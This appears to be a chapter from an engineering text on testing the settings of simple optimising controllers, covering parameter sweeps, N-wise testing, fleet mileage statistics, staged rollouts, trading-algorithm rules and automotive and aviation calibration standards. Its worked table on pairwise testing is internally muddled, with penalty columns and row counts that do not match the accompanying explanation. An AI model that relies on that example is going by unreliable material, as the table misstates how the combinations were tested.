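The easiest test needs no simulator. Testers write down pairs of outcomes that people would rank without hesitation, such as a late arrival and a collision, and calculate which one scores better under the objective. They can also list the decisions that the numbers produce. Someone reading a long table might not notice that 0.1 is too low for a post, but the mistake is obvious when wooden posts appear with leaves and plastic bags in a list of objects the invented planner will drive through.

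Ranking checks cover only the outcomes that somebody thought of. In a *parameter sweep*, testers run the controller in simulation with values from across the permitted range and record any harm. Testing ten values of one setting takes ten runs, but testing every combination of ten values for each of six settings takes a million. Guo (2021), in *Renesas Functional Safety Support for Automotive (3)*, describes how the chip maker Renesas reduces the number of runs for car software. One method is N-wise testing, which covers every combination of values for any N settings, rather than for all the settings together. Ten on–off settings have 1,024 combinations, but six runs can cover every combination of any two settings.

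These shortcuts can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined. Suppose the invented planner's weight can be 50 or 90, the post's score can be 0.1 or 0.2, and the delay penalty can be 4 or 8.

| Weight | Post's score | Penalty for driving on | Penalty for stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 4 | Stops |
| 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | Stops |
| 90 | 0.1 | 9 | 8 | Stops |
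| 90 | 0.2 | 18 | 4 | Stops |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 8 | Hits the post |

The top four runs include every pair of values, and the car stops in all of them. A tester who tested only for pairs could skip the bottom row, the only one of the eight combinations that causes a crash.

Testers should also try the worst values the rules allow. After the March price-cap incident, LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* proposed a public, independent review before Aave gives any automated agent power over its settings. The reviewers would work out what happens if the agent makes the most extreme update its limits permit. LlamaRisk wanted the same review for agents already in use, and pointed out that reviewers could do it without seeing the agents' code. They need to know only the limits and how the system responds to the values an agent sets.

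Testers should try values in the middle of a setting's range as well as at the ends, because Han and colleagues found unstable values of an ArduPilot setting between two stable ones. If a value is dangerous only alongside certain others, checking the combination is more precise than narrowing the range. For example, the invented planner could refuse to start if the penalty for driving through any solid object is lower than the penalty for stopping.

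Computers can help find better parameter values. In *Towards Automated Controller Parameter Design in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ares-Milian, Provan and Quinones-Grueiro (2025) tuned several PID controllers in an underwater-vehicle benchmark and cut the computing time by 86% by dividing the search into smaller ones. But a tuning program finds the values that work best in the situations it is given, so testers should judge those values in situations it never used.

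### Testing the controller

Testers check optimality by giving the controller thousands of situations and confirming that every optimality gap is within the specified tolerance. They should include crowded situations, where the search is hardest.

Car engineers use a similar method called back-to-back testing, in which they give the same inputs to a model of the software and to the finished code, then compare the outputs. ISO (2018) recommends this method in the software part of its standard ISO 26262, but warns that if engineers generated the code from the model, tests generated from the same model can't be the only check on both. A mistake in the model would appear in the code and in the tests. The method is also unlikely to reveal a bad setting, because the model and the code normally use the same values.

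Evaluators should test time limits against the longest search, not the average one, on the processor that the product will use. Suppose a planner searches ten times a second and misses its deadline once in a million searches. One car would miss a deadline about every 28 hours of driving, and a thousand cars on the road together would miss about 36 an hour.

Testers also need to create situations in which no action satisfies every limit, such as another driver cutting in too close. They check that the controller follows its specified fallback and that the fallback is safe. They need more than one such test, because a fallback that repeats the last command would look harmless if the car happened to be braking.

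To test stability, testers add delay to the simulation until the loop becomes unstable, then compare that delay with the longest they expect in use. For example, the security camera with a gain of 10 would pass with a delay of 0.1 seconds and fail with 0.2. They test for model error in the same way, by making the simulated motor stronger or weaker, the load heavier and the sensor less accurate. ISO cautions that a poor model of the machine can make test results wrong, so testers should measure the delay on the real machine before deciding how much is realistic.

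Testers can introduce faults deliberately to see whether the safeguards work. ISO gives the example of corrupting a calibration parameter, one of the numbers that engineers set to suit a particular vehicle. If the software accepts an absurd value and keeps controlling the vehicle, it needs a better check.

### Testing the closed loop

A controller that behaves well in fixed surroundings may behave badly among others that react to it. Testing it with copies of itself is a good start, since copies are available and often meet in practice. For example, two delivery robots might approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, each programmed to wait if the other is moving and go if the other is standing still. Both stop, see a stationary robot, start, and stop again. Testing the robot only with people, who usually step aside, would probably never reveal this problem.

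The next step is to add controllers with different rules, including extreme ones. If either bookseller on Amazon had tested its pricing program against a range of simulated rivals, the runaway prices would have appeared within a few rounds. Testers can't try every possible rival, so they should also check that the controller's hard limits hold against the most extreme ones.

These tests cover one combination of components, and changing any component can make the results out of date. In the school-bus recall, an old priority became dangerous when Waymo changed its predictions. Retesting should therefore include every setting that uses the changed component's output, even if the setting itself hasn't changed.

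ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, lists changes after which firms should consider retesting their trading programs, including new decision rules, different thresholds, a move into new markets, a replacement data feed and the retraining of a learned component (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. For example, if a firm retests only after changes of more than 5% and raises a limit by 4% every month, after a year the limit will be 60% higher and will never have been retested. The firm could avoid this by comparing each new value with the last one tested instead of the previous month's.

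### Why mileage misleads

Developers of self-driving cars often report how many miles their cars have driven. Even a large number of miles can include few encounters with the situation that matters.

Suppose a car has driven a million test miles without a failure, and a dangerous trigger, such as a post standing inside the edge of the road, comes up once every 50,000 miles. The car has met the trigger about 20 times. If it fails with probability p on each occasion, the chance of 20 encounters without a failure is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

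p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

At 95% confidence, the perfect record is therefore still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14% per encounter. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would meet the trigger about 2,000 times, so it could fail almost 280 times a year. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the car would need 299 encounters without a failure, which would take about 15 million miles.

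The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and vary in details such as speed and lighting. If the details are the same, a parameter failure recurs every time. A car whose table lists posts at 0.1 will hit the next post as well as the first. So will every other car with that table, because copies of a planner share all their settings, unlike human drivers, whose habits differ.

This makes rare triggers more dangerous than one would expect from a test record. Suppose a trigger comes up on average once in a million miles and always causes a crash. A million-mile test has a 37% chance of missing it. If the company then releases 1,000 cars and each drives 50,000 miles a year, the trigger will cause about 50 crashes in the first year.

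Mileage is a better measure of faults that occur at random, such as a failing memory chip, because every mile is a new test. A million miles without such a fault shows, at 95% confidence, that it happens no more than about three times per million miles. This figure applies only to the software and roads in the test, so a million motorway miles provide almost no evidence about pulling over in an alley.

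Simulation is far more efficient for known triggers, because testers can create 299 encounters with the post, at different speeds and angles and in different lighting, without driving 15 million miles. Road miles are still useful for finding triggers that nobody thought to simulate and for checking that the simulator is realistic.

### Releasing a change to the settings

Someone can change a setting in seconds, and the change can alter a controller's behaviour as much as rewriting its code would. Organisations therefore need safeguards between choosing a new value and deploying it everywhere.

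One safeguard is to limit each value and how far it can change at a time. These limits must also work in combination, as the March price-cap incident showed. The organisation should then run the new values on a copy of the live system, with current data, and check the results as well as the inputs.

In a staged rollout, a few copies of the controller receive the change before the rest. The trial has to last long enough for those copies to encounter the condition that triggers the harmful behaviour. Suppose a company with 3,000 cars updates 30 of them, and each drives 150 miles a day, for a total of 31,500 miles in a week. If the trigger occurs once every 50,000 miles on average, there is a 53% chance that none of the 30 cars encounters it that week. After the full release, the fleet would encounter it about nine times a day. The company could extend the trial or, more cheaply, send the 30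 cars to places where the trigger is common.

Finally, staff need a way to shut the controller off or restore its old settings. Switching off isn't always safe, because a car can't safely stop in a fast lane and a trading program may leave a large order half finished. Staff should also rehearse the return to the old version, since Knight's losses grew when its staff removed the new code from servers where it was working.

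### What the rules require of trading programs

Trading has some of the most detailed rules on testing and limits. The main EU rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. The closest US counterpart is the market access rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011).

| | EU: RTS 6 | US: rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|
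| Tests before release | Required, in a test system separate from live trading | Not specified |
| Limits on orders | Price, value, volume and number of messages | Price and size, plus a block on duplicates |
| Limits on total risk | Market and credit limits | Credit or capital limits for each customer and for the broker |
| Stopping a runaway program | Automatic cut-off after a set number of repeated executions, and a way to cancel all open orders at once | Rejection of orders that exceed the limits |
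| Annual check | Validation report and stress tests | Review of the controls, with certification by the chief executive |

RTS 6 also requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must record when it made a material change to the software, what the change was, who made it and who approved it. Outsiders had no such log in Aave's February dispute. RTS 6 also requires alerts within five seconds of the event, and the firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market.

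Knight's faulty program made roughly 1,500 trades a second, so more than 7,000 trades would have gone through before even a five-second alert arrived. An automatic cut-off could have acted sooner. ESMA also expects firms to add up the small orders that an algorithm sends and compare the total with the original order, a check that Knight's old code lacked.

ESMA's briefing does not bind firms, but it explains how supervisors should read RTS 6 in 2026. It says firms must have *hard blocks*, which traders can't override, even by splitting a blocked order. It also recommends *soft blocks*, which warn a trader at a lower threshold.

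A limit is also a setting, so it can be badly chosen. A maximum order of 100,000 shares, for example, is cautious for a stock that trades 50 million shares a day but nearly useless for one that trades 20,000. *Market Access Rule*, part of a 2026 report by FINRA, the organisation that oversees US brokers, describes firms whose thresholds did not suit their business. Some firms had no adequate procedure for making sure temporary increases in credit limits ended. Others left certain types of order out of their price checks or let an exchange choose their limits. FINRA recommends testing whether the limits would stop bad orders in different scenarios, including a large order in a thinly traded stock.

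The rules would be less likely to catch a program like Waddell & Reed's. Its total order was the size the company intended, and each piece was small, so limits on order size would probably not have stopped it. RTS 6 requires annual stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months, but these measure whether the system can handle the load. A program that sells 9% of the market's volume would sell twice as fast when volume doubled, and could still pass the test. A more relevant requirement is that algorithms must not contribute to disorderly trading and must keep working effectively in stressed markets.

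### Calibration data in cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 has separate requirements for *configuration data*, which determine how engineers build a version of the software, and *calibration data*, which are values they apply to the software afterwards, such as a braking threshold for a particular model of car. The 2018 edition is likely to remain current until 2027. *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, from the safety company UL, predicts that a replacement that year will extend these requirements for machine learning.

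For calibration data, ISO requires manufacturers to specify:

- the valid values and what each one is for
- the range, scaling and units, and how these depend on the operating state
- the known dependencies between different calibration values, and between calibration and configuration data.

This list covers several of the mistakes described earlier, including wrong units and mismatched pairs of values. Manufacturers must check the released numbers against their specification and check that the software provides its safety functions with those numbers. Each number must meet the same safety level, from A to D, as the most demanding safety requirement it could violate, so a number that could disable the brakes needs as much care as the braking code.

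Manufacturers also need to detect accidental changes after release. ISO highly recommends plausibility checks at every safety level. For level D, the strictest, it also highly recommends storing the data twice and using error-detecting codes. These methods protect a value from corruption whether or not it was well chosen.

A supplier whose software goes into many different cars can't know every customer's settings in advance. Guo explains two ways to deal with this. The supplier or customer can test the exact settings in the finished product, or the supplier can test a permitted range and the customer can show that its settings fall within it. Testing a range avoids repeated work, but the supplier has to cover enough combinations to justify the range.

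Aviation has a similar rule. The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, calls the numbers *parameter data items*. According to *FTP 1034* (2024), a discussion paper from RTCA, which publishes the standard, engineers must verify that each file of these items is "correct and complete". The file must have the structure defined in the software's requirements and contain nothing that those requirements don't define. *FTP 1000*, a related discussion paper, raises an awkward case in which staff fill in the file during manufacturing or maintenance, after regulators have certified the aircraft. The regulators therefore have to decide whether the software complies before the final numbers exist.

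Both standards are better at catching a value that differs from the intended one than at catching an intended value that is dangerous. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the limit of 2.5 degrees on each stabiliser movement was the value Boeing intended, so checking it against the specification would have shown no error. The ISO standard requires evidence that the specified values satisfy the safety requirements, but that helps only if somebody has written the right requirement.

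### Do simple optimisers need only better settings?

One can reasonably argue that simple optimisers fail mainly through bad settings, and so need only better settings. A person can read a simple optimiser's code, and if many people use the same code, any of them may find its bugs. A setting may be unique to one machine, and people can change it with far less work and review than the code. In their tests of ROCAS, Feng and colleagues found a setting that prevented the crash in most categories of accident. A better setting can also prevent harm that has another cause, as a lower gain does when the security camera's motor responds late.

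But even if changing a setting would prevent a crash, the original setting did not necessarily cause it, as the red truck example showed. The available bug counts also don't show that bad settings cause most of the harm. In the three vehicle cases with full official investigations, a better parameter value alone would probably not have prevented the harm.

When controllers interact, the right setting for one depends on the settings of the others, which their owners can change at any time. Even if the two booksellers had found multipliers that kept prices steady, either could have made prices unstable again the next day by changing its multiplier.

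Model error is a more serious problem because it can mislead people looking for better settings. In Doyle's example, raising the weights made the real loop more fragile, although the controller was still optimal for the model.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if most failures did come from settings. If 80 of every 100 harmful failures came from settings, perfect settings would still leave the other 20. Finding those settings also requires a working solver and a simulation that includes realistic delays and other controllers. A simulation that left out the security camera's delay would favour the gain of 10, because the simulated camera would reach its target sooner. Engineers therefore need to test the controller and measure its delays before they tune it.
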